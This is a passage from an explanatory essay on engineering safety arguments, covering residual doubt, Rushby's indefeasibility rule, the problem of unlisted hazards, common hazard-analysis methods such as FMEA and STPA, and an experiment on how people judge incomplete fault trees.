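Goodenough and Weinstock put the uncertain measurements into this formula and find 99% confidence that C is within 0.05 of 5, but only 66% confidence that it is within 0.02. The evidence falls well short of establishing the claim, even though the theorem is beyond doubt.

The formula also shows that the team should measure the angle more precisely instead of wasting time checking the proof again. If the angle is 91 degrees, C is about 5.04, and the error is twice what the claim allows, but an error of 0.02 in either short side changes C by less than 0.02. Goodenough and Weinstock also consider the possibility that the triangle isn't flat. If someone draws it on a football 22 cm across, with short sides of 3 cm and 4 cm, the third side is about 4.96 cm.

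Goodenough and Weinstock's more realistic claim is that nobody can start an engine without first proving that they are an authorised user. The evidence is a proof about a state machine, a diagram of the system's possible states and the steps between them. The proof shows that an unauthorised user cannot reach the state "start engine". To show that the diagram is accurate, they suggest evidence that a tool produced it from the actual code, that every state is reachable, and that earlier versions failed the proof. Reachability matters because a diagram in which nobody could start the engine would easily pass the proof.

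But the tool may have translated the code wrongly, which starts the regress again. A thief might also bypass the authorisation system and hot-wire the engine. In the triangle example, the team could calculate how much the model's inaccuracies mattered. Goodenough and Weinstock say they were fortunate to have a way of doing this, and a team with a state machine will usually have no such formula.

### Are endless doubts idle?

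Someone may object that many of these doubts are not worth having. In an 1868 essay, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce told readers not to pretend to doubt in philosophy what they do not doubt in their hearts. He thought that genuine doubt needs a positive reason. On this view, a reviewer who asks "What if the user logs are false?" without any sign that they are has not raised a genuine doubt.

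Safety teams nevertheless write down doubts that they don't feel, and they are right to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to generate doubts deliberately as a guard against confirmation bias, since a team may be slow to feel uneasy about its own design. Writing down "the logs may be false" helps a team search for problems, but it isn't evidence that the logs are false. Peirce's point is a good reason not to reject a safety argument merely because someone can question it, but it isn't a good reason to stop asking questions.

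In *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that doubt depends on taking some things for granted, which he compared to the hinges on which a door turns. Someone who checks a logbook for errors assumes that the ink has not rearranged itself overnight. If they doubted even that, they could not check anything.

What people take for granted can be false, or become false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one of Wittgenstein's examples, that nobody has ever been to the Moon. *On Certainty*, the book it comes from, was published in 1969, the year of the first Moon landing. This matters for safety because people are unlikely to write down an assumption that everybody shares. A team that has always lived near sea level may never question whether water boils at 100 °C.

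Other philosophers hold that to know something, we need to rule out only the relevant alternatives. J. L. Austin gave an example in 1946: if I say there is a goldfinch in the garden, I should be able to explain why it isn't some other bird, but I don't have to prove that it isn't stuffed unless there is a special reason to suspect that it is.

In Fred Dretske's 1970 example, a father tells his son that the animals in a zoo enclosure are zebras. They look like zebras and the sign says "Zebras", so most of us would say that he knows what they are. But he has no evidence that they aren't mules the zoo has painted with stripes. Dretske thought that the father still knows they are zebras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible reply, that once somebody raises the possibility of painted mules, the father is no longer justified in believing that the animals are zebras. It also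 suggests that if he had a good reason to suspect painted mules, he would have to rule them out first.

In a safety argument, the equivalent of the painted mule might be two sensors failing at once. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system that can withstand one sensor failure, which experience indicates is enough, although more sensors could always fail. The team may reasonably set that possibility aside until it learns that all the sensors came from the same faulty batch.

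Relevance can depend on facts that the team doesn't know. A father at a zoo that paints mules to look like zebras has the same evidence as a father at a zoo that doesn't. To show that double failures are irrelevant, the team needs records of past failures and a rule for inferring future ones, and it could be wrong about either. Under the theory, the team may therefore ignore remote possibilities, but it can't use the theory to determine which possibilities are remote.

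How much a team may ignore also seems to depend on what is at stake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a faint memory of orange juice in the fridge may be enough to justify believing there is some, but it may not be enough if the person is diabetic and needs sugar quickly. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes affect justification, but engineers work on a similar principle. The guidance for aircraft software calls for both high-level and low-level requirements at its three strictest levels of assurance, but only high-level requirements at the next level down.

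All these replies depend on fallibilism, the view that we can know something without being certain of it. I may know that my car is where I parked it this morning, even though somebody could have stolen it since. Bloomfield and Rushby write that, as fallible humans, we cannot know that the premises of a safety argument are true. A fallibilist would say that we sometimes can, though without a guarantee. In practice the disagreement is small, because Bloomfield and Rushby ask only for a well-justified belief, and nobody in this debate thinks that regulators should wait for certainty.

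### Possible doubt and reasonable doubt

The regress shows that someone can always raise a doubt, but not that a reasonable doubt always remains. Any finite piece of work leaves something unexamined. If nobody has checked the laboratory clock, that is not a reason to think the clock is wrong. A regulator who rejected arguments only because they left something unexamined would have to reject every argument, including those for the safest systems in use.

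The gap between models and the world, together with later changes, can provide the kind of positive reason for doubt that Peirce asked for. If similar systems have often met conditions that their designers left out, that history is a reason to expect the same of the next one. A team may therefore have good reason to think that its list of hazards is too short, even if it has no particular reason to doubt any item on it. The strength of this reason depends on how often such lists have turned out to be incomplete, which is an empirical question. It may be very weak for a kettle of a kind that millions of people have used for decades, but it is likely to be much stronger for the first reactor of a new design.

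## Residual doubt and the decision to stop

A team that can't examine every doubt has to stop work with some of them unresolved. When Goodenough and colleagues finished their keypad example, two doubts remained. The trial users might have been atypical, and so might the conditions of use. They call this residual doubt, a term that covers any reason for doubt that a team has identified but not eliminated, regardless of how much the team has studied it.

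Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, use the term more strictly. They mean a doubt that the team could not eliminate or mitigate, but examined and consciously accepted because the risk is insignificant. By August 2025, they also let a team accept doubts that it has chosen not to eliminate. This is realistic, since some doubts are not worth the effort of settling.

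The choice of definition affects the verdict on an argument. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, an open doubt leaves a claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, but an accepted doubt doesn't affect whether the argument counts as sound. Suppose the keypad team marks "the trial users were atypical" as accepted. The doubt no longer counts against the claim, although nobody has run another trial, and the argument now depends on a judgement that the doubt doesn't matter. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require the team to justify each acceptance by showing that the likelihood of having wrongly accepted the doubt, combined with the worst that could follow, is below some threshold for concern.

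### Risks, deficits and doubts nobody has had

Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after engineers have done what they can. Risk here means likelihood multiplied by consequences. Residual risk can exist with hardly any doubt, since a manufacturer may know from long records that one kettle in a million scalds somebody each year. Conversely, a perfectly safe kettle is still in doubt if nobody has checked its cut-out. Bloomfield and Rushby connect the two by asking what harm would follow if a doubt turned out to be justified. They often write "residual risks" to mean the accepted doubts themselves, which can confuse readers.

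In 2011, Hawkins and colleagues proposed a separate confidence argument and used the term "residual assurance deficits". According to Goodenough and colleagues, the confidence argument for a step in a safety argument contains three claims: that credible support exists for the step, that the team has identified the assurance deficits, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable. A deficit is an uncertainty about some part of the argument, such as "we know little about the trial users", so it can be vaguer than a defeater such as "the trial users were atypical".

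The claim that the team has identified the deficits is the hardest of the three to defend, because it is true only if the search for doubts succeeded. Goodenough and colleagues add that writing a confidence argument for every step of a very large safety case may not be practical, so teams have to give priority to the riskiest steps. For the other steps, having no recorded doubts may mean only that nobody looked for any.

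An unidentified defeater is a reason for doubt that exists but that nobody has thought of, such as a fourth design error in the keypad. A team can't grade or accept it. The team can write down "we may have missed something", but this is a doubt about the search and doesn't show what was missed or how much harm it could do.

### What to do with a doubt that won't go away

A team may be able to reduce residual doubt by changing the system. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a system can withstand two faults but might encounter a third. The engineers could add equipment to withstand the third, which would leave doubt about a fourth. That doubt is presumably smaller, but the new equipment has its own failure modes, and somebody has to look for them.

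A team can also narrow the claim. For the system that occasionally fails in the cold, the team could replace "the system is safe" with "the system is safe above freezing", which the failures don't contradict. But anyone deciding whether to put the system into service then needs a further claim, that nobody will run it below freezing. If the system is a pump in an unheated shed in Norway, a warning in the manual is weak support for that claim. A thermostat that shuts the pump down at 2 °C is much better support, but then the team has changed the system as well as the claim.

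Putting a number into the claim is another way to weaken it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare a developer's claim that its AI system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a certain amount of harm is no greater than some percentage. The developer may well have more confidence in the weaker claim, but the people who must approve the system then have to decide whether that percentage is tolerable. Narrowing a claim is dangerous because they may not notice it has been narrowed, and almost any system is safe under some description of its use.

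If the doubt concerns future conditions, a team can monitor the system in operation. For example, someone who counts pedestrians at a railway crossing every year will notice when a school opens nearby. Monitoring works when the team knows what to watch for and can act before much harm is done.

Barrett and colleagues describe a case in which neither is assured. They examine a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models) poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Evaluators can't test whether the system would help with kinds of attack that nobody has invented, so the template relies on monitoring after release. It includes the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days.

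Suppose there is some doubt about whether the monitors would notice an attack within a day, as the plan requires. To accept that doubt, the developer has to estimate how likely such an attack is and how much damage it would do before anyone noticed. But the monitoring is there because nobody can foresee the attack, so nobody can make these estimates convincingly. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more, which would need its own argument to show that it was sufficient.

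The remaining option is to accept the doubt and record it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to do this for doubt about a third fault. The team can write an assumption, "there will be no more than two faults", and give the probability that it is wrong, or it can attach the unresolved doubt to the step of the argument that it affects. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the second because it acknowledges the concern more explicitly. That seems right, since a reader may mistake an assumption for something the team has settled.

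### The kinds of doubt a team may be asked to accept

To classify residual doubts, Bloomfield and Rushby ask how a claim C could be false although the argument for it appears complete. Software can check that the parts of the argument connect properly, so they set that possibility aside. What remains is that the subclaims may not guarantee the claim, that the evidence may not establish the lowest claims, or that a step of reasoning may be wrong for this system. Each time they don't know a probability they replace it with 1, the most cautious value, and they arrive at

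P(C is false) ≤ P(deductiveness doubts) + P(evidential doubts) + P(interior doubts)

*Deductiveness doubts* concern whether the subclaims cover everything. For example, an argument that covers only zero, one or two faults does not guarantee safety if there can be three.

*Evidential doubts* concern the evidence. A team should already have weighed each piece, so Bloomfield and Rushby reserve this category mainly for small worries that affect many pieces at once. For example, a static analysis tool raises alarms that it can't settle, and people have to decide which are false. The team could slightly lower its confidence in every claim that relies on such a decision, but the general worry would then be hard to see. If the team instead records it once, as a doubt about human review of alarms, it can assess the total effect.

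*Interior doubts* concern steps that are logically in order but may not apply in this particular argument. If only the written justification is unconvincing, the team should write a better one, though Bloomfield and Rushby would occasionally let the team accept the doubt. They don't allow this if the team suspects that the step is wrong, because the consequences could be serious.

Bloomfield and Rushby state the inequality on the condition that the team has correctly identified all the residual doubts. If it hasn't, the three terms on the right cover only the known doubts, and the probability that C is false may be higher than their sum. A small sum is therefore not evidence that the team has found every doubt.

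Barrett and colleagues suspect that the original three categories don't cover all the uncertainty about advanced AI, particularly about future developments. They therefore propose a fourth, *contextual doubt*, for doubts that arise from external factors that significantly affect safety but are beyond the developer's control. They relate it to the operational design domain, which is the environment and conditions in which a system is designed to operate safely. They call their analysis preliminary.

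Logically, the category of contextual doubt is probably unnecessary. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the third fault to "uncertainty in the environment", but class it as a deductiveness doubt because the argument lacks a premise about how many faults will occur. Likewise, a doubt about how attackers will behave next year is a doubt about a missing or shaky premise. The three original categories sort doubts by the part of the argument they affect, while contextual doubt sorts them by their source, so one doubt can belong to both schemes. The label may still be useful in practice, because a team can settle a doubt about its own reasoning before release, but someone has to keep watching the outside world afterward.

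### When small doubts add up

A team that accepts doubts one at a time may end up with an unacceptable number of them. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore grade doubts by the risk they pose both individually and together.

| Grade | Meaning | What the team must do |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | One such doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern | Eliminate or mitigate it |
| Minor | One is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | Keep count and assess the total |
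| Manageable | A class of minor doubts whose number and combined severity are below the threshold | May accept the class |
| Negligible | Even many doubts of this kind are together below the threshold | May accept them |

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of minor doubts is the human review of alarms, where ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not. Suppose that each dismissed alarm has one chance in 10,000 of being a real error that will cause a serious accident, and that the threshold is one in 500. Ten dismissed alarms add up to a risk of at most one in 1,000, which is under the threshold. A hundred add up to about one in 100, which is five times the threshold, even though the risk from each alarm is the same. They suggest using a more powerful tool, which would leave fewer alarms for people to judge, or adding a different kind of analysis.

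Their example of negligible doubts is a tool's warnings about programming style. There may be thousands of these, but their consequences are trivial.

Numbers alone can make a risk look smaller or larger than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a self-driving car's vision system may fail quite often because it can misread scenes for many different reasons, even if each is rare. But these mistakes may have no consequences if each affects a single video frame and the frames before and after it are right.

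As Bloomfield and Rushby word it, a team checks the total for each class separately, so an argument with five classes of minor doubt, each just under the threshold, could carry nearly five times the risk that anyone intended to accept. A team could also bring a worrying class under the threshold by splitting it in two. The sensible remedy is to check the total across all classes as well. The summary in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) is stricter than the table and calls for eliminating all but negligible risks, though "negligible" there may just include any manageable class.

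All of this depends on estimates that may be hard to get. For the third fault, the team can base its estimate on records of past failures. For the alarms, Bloomfield and Rushby think the best a team can do may be to collect statistics on how often human reviewers are wrong, since it can hardly work out the consequences of errors it hasn't found. For now, they leave both the risks and the threshold to "best-efforts expert review". Barrett and colleagues, who tried to apply the scheme, found no method in it for assessing the risk of a doubt.

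### Indefeasibility as the rule for stopping

A team can use the grades to decide which known doubts it may leave, but it also has to decide when to stop looking for new ones. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes a rule for this from a philosophical debate about knowledge. In an example of Bertrand Russell's, Alice believes that it is two o'clock because she sees a clock that reads two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet most of us would say that she doesn't know the time. Some philosophers respond that a justification is good enough for knowledge only if it is indefeasible, meaning that no fact would destroy it if the believer learned of it. Alice's justification is defeasible because learning that the clock had stopped would destroy it.

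A misleading fact can cast doubt on a true belief. Suppose we see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to us, his mother says that Tom is away and that his identical twin is in the library. Hearing this would make us doubt what we saw, but she has dementia, there is no twin, and Tom did steal the book. Philosophers therefore require only that no defeater remains *undefeated*. Rushby thinks this requirement invites an infinite regress, so he asks engineers only for well-justified belief.

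This changes the rule considerably. The philosophers judge a belief against whatever facts exist, so Alice's belief fails even if nobody could have suspected the clock. Rushby asks whether the believer has dealt with the objections, and Alice fails because she never considered that the clock might be faulty.

Bloomfield and Rushby have since reworded the rule several times. In the June 2020 version of their manifesto, they wanted a team to be so sure it had dealt with every doubt that no new information would change its evaluation, or, "more realistically, we cannot imagine any". Taken literally, this is too strict, because anyone can imagine learning that a third fault has occurred.

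In a later version, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that there will always be some residual doubts. They consider an argument indefeasible if the team knows about these doubts, has examined them, and has made a conscious decision about them, but add that "Indefeasibility is lost when there may be doubts that we do not know about". By October 2024, the test in their summary was that "no credible new information would change the judgement". New information no longer has to be unimaginable, and can even be quite likely, provided that it wouldn't alter the decision.

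A less critical system needs less evidence. Rushby says a team can't save work by dropping a subclaim, because that leaves the argument incomplete, but it can accept weaker evidence for its subclaims. The guidance for aircraft software works somewhat like this. It sets 71 objectives (roughly, items of evidence) for the most critical software, and 69, 62 and 26 for the next three levels.

Rushby also separates doubts that more work of the same kind would reduce from doubts that it wouldn't. Tests only sample a system's behaviour, and a team can decide how large a sample is enough. But if the method for telling a pass from a fail is faulty, more tests won't help. Rushby calls this second kind of doubt "noetic" and requires the team to eliminate it.

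### Can any argument meet the rule?

The sentence about unknown doubts seems to make the rule impossible to satisfy. Every check relies on something unchecked, so there may always be doubts that a team doesn't know about. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that nobody can know that a team has identified all the hazards. They concede that a hazard-by-hazard argument about a system shows that "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe", rather than that the system is safe in all circumstances.

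Rushby had anticipated the objection about "unknown unknowns". Part of his reply is that some lists are complete. For example, if a system has only three parts, which run one after another and take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the whole takes at most 9 milliseconds plus the time needed to pass work between them.

Nothing guarantees that a list of hazards is complete. Rushby therefore relies on a side-claim that the team has found all the hazards, and his evidence for it includes the method's past performance. He grants that philosophers may call this hubris. But saying "this is where we make our stand" gives reviewers a claim to challenge, while saying "this holds under these conditions, but there may be others" commits the team to very little. The rule is a standard for justifying a belief, and people can meet it without knowing everything.

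This succeeds as a defence of the rule's purpose. It also suggests a better reading of the troublesome sentence, in which "there may be doubts" means that there is some positive reason for doubt. On this reading, an argument can meet the rule, and an unsupported "you might have missed something" does not defeat it.

But on this reading, the outcome depends on who decides which doubts are credible. Two engineers who search for an afternoon will run out of objections more easily than ten who search for a year, so running out is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. Rushby therefore calls for vigorous examination by several reviewers with different points of view. Barrett and colleagues would have a team challenge its own argument first, then bring in colleagues who didn't help to write it, and finally outsiders. Only the doubts that remain after these challenges would count as residual.

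Rushby also thinks that the rule helps a team dismiss nuisance objections, because as an argument nears completion, most new objections will repeat ones already answered. That is probably true, but an objection that is new and correct may also look like a nuisance, especially to people who have nearly finished.

The evidence about the search can be a bigger problem. Suppose a system has twenty hazards, and a method of hazard analysis has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The probability that it finds them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even a diligent team could not justify using "we have found all the hazards" as a premise. It would have to keep looking or show that any hazards it missed would not change the decision, which is difficult when nobody knows what they are.

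An argument can meet the rule where there is good reason to believe the search was nearly exhaustive. Rushby says assurance depends on considering every possible contingency, which requires that people can know and list the possibilities. He thinks designers of conventional airliners can do this, partly because they can make conservative choices that keep the aircraft predictable. He is less sure about self-driving cars on busy freeways, software whose internal structure is opaque because it came from machine learning, and medical devices that staff connect together for the first time at a patient's bedside. For these he proposes gathering some of the evidence, and completing the argument, while the system is running, though in 2020 he described this as a topic for future research.

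## The claim that every failure mode has been found

Rushby's stopping rule works only if a team can defend the claim that it has found all the hazards. A completeness claim like this may be about hazards ("we have identified every hazard of this system") or about failure modes ("we have identified everything that could cause this hazard").

Suppose engineers analysing a train's automatic doors list three hazards: the doors may open while the train is moving, close on a passenger, or stay shut when people need to escape. Dealing with these hazards is enough only if the list is complete. If the doors can also open on the side away from the platform, a passenger may step out onto the track even if the engineers have dealt with the other three hazards.

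A completeness claim means that the engineers have listed every *relevant* hazard, which excludes events such as a meteorite strike. The claim can be false because the engineers never thought of a relevant hazard, or because they thought of it and wrongly dismissed it. If they dismissed it, they probably left a note that a reviewer can question, but there is no such record for a hazard that nobody thought of.

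The claim also has to cover combinations of hazards. Twenty hazards make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. No team will examine all of these in detail, so the claim requires a reason to believe that most of them are harmless.

Rushby pointed out that some lists are complete, but they are complete only for the facts they cover. For example, a train is either moving or stationary, and its doors are either fully closed or not, so there are exactly four combinations. This list doesn't include which side the platform is on, so an engineer could check all four without thinking of doors that open onto the track.

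### Evidence about the search

A completeness claim usually rests on the argument that competent people diligently applied a recognised method of hazard analysis. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote template arguments for autonomous systems that use machine learning, and their hazard analysis template separates claims about inputs from claims about outputs. The input claims are that the criteria for judging risk are adequate, the process is appropriate and the analysts are suitably qualified and experienced. The output claim is that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios.

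A team can use certificates, procedures and minutes of meetings to document that competent analysts followed a good process. But such analysts still sometimes miss things, so the claim that every failure mode has been found can be false even when all the claims about the analysts and their process are true. A reader can't tell from the minutes of a careful meeting whether it missed a hazard.

The records are some evidence for the claim because they rule out a careless search, which would presumably miss more. The strength of that evidence depends on how often diligent searches with this method have missed something serious on similar systems. If they have done so one time in a hundred, diligence is strong evidence of completeness. If they have done so half the time, the claim is about as likely to be false as true, even with perfect records. A safety argument that describes the method and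 the analysts but not the method's past miss rate omits the most important figure.

In their keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues record this doubt in the diagram as an undercutting defeater. A reviewer can respond by suggesting a fourth design error, such as a key so stiff that a nurse wearing gloves thinks she has pressed it when she hasn't. If no reviewer can think of one, the team has learned only that another search found nothing.

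### Ruling out everything on the list

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning eliminative inference. Suppose a car won't start, and a mechanic thinks the battery, the fuel or the ignition must be at fault. He rules out the battery and the fuel, so he blames the ignition. This is valid if one of the three is at fault, but the exhaust pipe may be blocked instead. In that case his conclusion is wrong even though each of his tests was accurate.

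A safety team may rule out every failure mode on its list and conclude that nothing is wrong. If the list is missing a failure mode, the system may run normally for years before anyone finds out. A mechanic who wrongly blames the ignition will discover his mistake sooner, because the car still won't start after the repair.

Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they can think of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that they have repeatedly failed to think of rivals that the same evidence supported equally well, including some that later scientists accepted. His examples include the succession of theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes, then Newton, then modern physics. The evidence people had when they accepted each earlier theory also supported the later ones, which nobody had yet imagined. Stanford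 concluded that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too, at least in fundamental theories about matters remote from experience, and he called this the problem of unconceived alternatives.

His argument is stronger than the sceptic's remark that we might always be wrong, because it rests on a track record, the sort of positive reason for doubt that Peirce demanded. It also doesn't require anyone to identify the missing alternative.

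In one reply, the philosopher Michael Devitt argued in 2011 that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of earlier scientists are a poor guide to how today's scientists will do. Hazard analysts could make the same argument about their own field, since they now have structured methods that engineers lacked a century ago. But they would need to show that these methods reduce omissions and don't just produce longer documents.

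Another reply is that the argument doesn't apply to every case. Stanford accepts eliminative inference where we have good reason to think we can list all the serious possibilities. A mechanic who has repaired thousands of cars of the same model may well have such a reason, but the designers of a new kind of system usually don't.

Missing an alternative can also be harmless. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's mechanics because the theory that replaced it gives almost exactly the same answers for bridges. Similarly, a train that cannot draw power unless every door is shut protects passengers if a door fails to close before departure, whether the cause is a broken motor, a software error or something nobody listed. Such a safeguard makes the list of *failure modes* less critical, but it does not protect against an unlisted *hazard*, such as the doors opening on the wrong side at a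 station.

### The probability of "none of the above"

Someone who reasons with probabilities can try to assign one to the unlisted possibilities. The probabilities of all the possible explanations have to add up to 1, so if the list might be incomplete, it needs an entry for "something else". The philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis in 1970.

For a safety team, the catch-all is M, the hypothesis that at least one serious hazard is missing from the list. Suppose the team searches again and finds nothing new, which we can call F. By Bayes's theorem,

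P(M | F) = P(F | M) P(M) / [P(F | M) P(M) + P(not M)]

The last term is simply P(not M) because a search for missing hazards is certain to find none if there are none.

Suppose the team initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a hazard is missing from its list. If the search would overlook a missing hazard only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%, and the team has good reason to stop. If the search would overlook it 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%, and the team has learned almost nothing, though its report would look the same as in the first case.

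P(F | M) is hard to choose because M covers every hazard that the team might have missed. The search might be very likely to find a badly labelled button but very unlikely to find a door seal that hardens after ten winters. To get one figure for P(F | M), the team has to say how likely each missing hazard is without knowing what the hazards are, and P(M) is no easier to choose.

In 1990, the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed that scientists avoid the difficulty by comparing only the theories they have. Dividing the probability of one theory by that of another cancels out the catch-all. This can help a physicist choose between two theories, but a regulator has to decide whether the system is safe, and knowing which of two known hazards is more likely doesn't settle that.

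A team could instead estimate P(M) from experience. If three of the last ten comparable analyses turned out to have missed a serious hazard, 0.3 is a reasonable starting value. This doesn't require imagining the missing hazard, but people will disagree about which analyses are comparable, and some of the other seven may have missed hazards that nobody has found yet.

### Can a fruitless search be evidence?

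Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger gave a more hopeful reply in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). Some physicists trust theories they have not been able to test directly, such as string theory, partly because many clever people have looked for an alternative and found none. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger proved that this failure can count as evidence for a theory.

The argument depends on the number of alternatives to the theory, which nobody knows. The fewer there are, the more likely it is that a search finds none and that the theory is right. A search that finds none should therefore make us more confident that there are few alternatives, and so more confident that the theory is right. The proof assumes that we aren't already certain how many alternatives there are, and that the failed search bears on the theory only through that number.

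The searchers may also have failed because the problem is hard. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger include this difficulty in their model, and a small example applies the same idea to hazard analysis. Suppose a list of hazards is equally likely to be complete or to be missing one. The system is equally likely to be easy to analyse, in which case a search finds a missing hazard 90% of the time, or hard, in which case it finds one 10% of the time. Whether the system is easy or hard is independent of whether a hazard is missing.

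When the team searches for more failure modes and finds none, the probability that its list is complete rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. But the probability that the system is hard to analyse also rises, from 0.5 to about 0.63, which gives the team less reason to trust its search.

The argument therefore shows that a fruitless search is some evidence that there is nothing to find, but not how strong that evidence is. To judge that, a team has to know how good its method is at finding failure modes, which depends on how the method works.

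### How the methods search

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports that more than 100 safety analysis techniques are in industrial use, though analysts regularly apply only a few. Four of the best known are failure mode and effects analysis, fault tree analysis, HAZOP and STPA. In each, analysts start with a description of the system and ask the same questions about every item in it, which makes the search much more thorough than free discussion. But the questions don't cover items that the description leaves out.

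One of Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's examples is a train door system with four main parts: a controller, an actuator that moves the door, the door itself and a sensor that reports the door's position. The controller also receives signals about the train's position and about emergencies. The four methods would search this system quite differently.

**Failure mode and effects analysis** (FMEA) works upwards from the parts.

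1. The analysts divide the system into parts and write down what each one is for.
2. For each part, they ask how it could fail. The door sensor, for instance, might report "closed" when the door is open.
3. They work out the effects on the rest of the system (the train leaves with its door open) and the possible causes (a bent bracket).
4. They give each failure mode scores for severity, probability and detectability, and multiply these to get a risk priority number.
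5. They recommend changes, usually starting with the highest numbers.

This method is good at finding single failures, and the analysts can easily show that they have considered every part. But *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) notes that FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time. An analyst may decide that a jammed door is harmless because the sensor will report it, and that a faulty sensor is harmless because the door will normally be closed. Each judgement is reasonable, but if both parts fail together, the train leaves with its door open. A single event can make several parts fail together, as when a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged all five emergency cooling systems.

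The scoring can also hide a failure mode that the team has found. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that the scores only put failures in order, so it makes no sense to multiply them. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability has a product of 192, and so does one that scores 8, 3 and 8. If the team raises both severity scores by one point, the product rises to 256 for the mild, frequent failure and to 216 for the grave, infrequent one. A team that acts only on the highest numbers may then address the wrong failure.

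**Fault tree analysis** works downwards from a hazard. The analysts put the hazard at the top, say "the train moves with a door open", and ask what could bring it about. They join the causes with AND and OR, and break each one down until they reach basic events. Suppose that a false signal that the train has stopped would be enough by itself to open the doors, and that otherwise the door has to jam *and* the sensor has to report it closed. Then

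hazard = false signal OR (jammed door AND faulty sensor)

The smallest sets of events that produce the hazard are {false signal} and {jammed door, faulty sensor}. Engineers call these minimal cut sets, and FMEA tends to miss the second, which is a combination of two events.

A fault tree can't reveal a new hazard, because analysts have to name the hazard before they draw the tree. Someone who has never thought of doors opening on the wrong side will not draw a tree for it. Analysts can also miss causes of a hazard they have named. They can work out exactly what follows from the branches they drew, which may make the tree look more complete than it is.

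**HAZOP**, short for "hazard and operability study", began in the chemical industry. Analysts use it to look for ways a system could depart from its design. According to Sulaman and colleagues, a leader usually takes a team of five or six analysts with different backgrounds through the design. The team applies standard guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "early" and "late", to each thing that should happen. If a train's doors should open at a station, "early" suggests doors that open before the train stops, and "no" suggests doors that stay shut and trap passengers in a fire. The team then looks for causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

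The guide words make people consider departures from the design they might otherwise find too silly to mention. But somebody still has to work out what "reverse" could mean for a door, and a tired team may just say "not applicable". A team looking for departures may also overlook harm that occurs when everything works as designed.

**STPA** (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed from 2004, aims at exactly that kind of harm. Leveson (2013), in *STPA Primer*, says that it finds a larger set of causes than older techniques, many of which involve no failure at all. The analysts begin with the accidents they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what, including the feedback that each controller receives. For each command, they then ask whether there could be a hazard if

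- the controller doesn't give it when it is needed;
- the controller gives it when it is unsafe;
- it comes too early or too late;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

Lastly, they look for reasons why each of these could happen. Suppose the designers program the controller to keep the doors shut unless the train is at a platform. A fire breaks out, and the train stops in a tunnel. The passengers can't get out, even though the sensors are accurate and the software meets its specification. An analyst who asks what happens if nobody gives the "open" command will probably think of this, while one who asks how each part could break may not.

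STPA depends on its control diagram as much as FMEA depends on its list of parts. If the diagram leaves out the guard who can override the controller, the analysts will not ask what happens when the guard does so at the wrong moment. Some hazards also have little to do with control. A flammable door panel neither gives nor receives commands, so it would be easy to leave out of the diagram.

### People shown an incomplete tree

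An experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) suggests that reviewers are less likely than we might hope to notice when analysts have missed something. The experiment used a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems".

The researchers gave the full tree to 93 students. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone imagined 100 delays caused by a car failing to start and estimated how many came from each branch. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

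Students who saw the full tree attributed 39% of the delays to the starting system, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other". Someone who sees a tree without those three branches should therefore put about 46.8% under "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports what people actually did, including professional car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

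| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Given to "other" | Expected for "other" | Part of the missing share that people moved to "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

The last column is calculated from their figures. The first group of students, for example, should have added 39 percentage points to "other" but added only 6.2. They assigned the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%.

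Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little unfair, since the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing share to "other" as the students did on the same shortened tree. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so the difference may be partly luck. Despite years of work in the subject, the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

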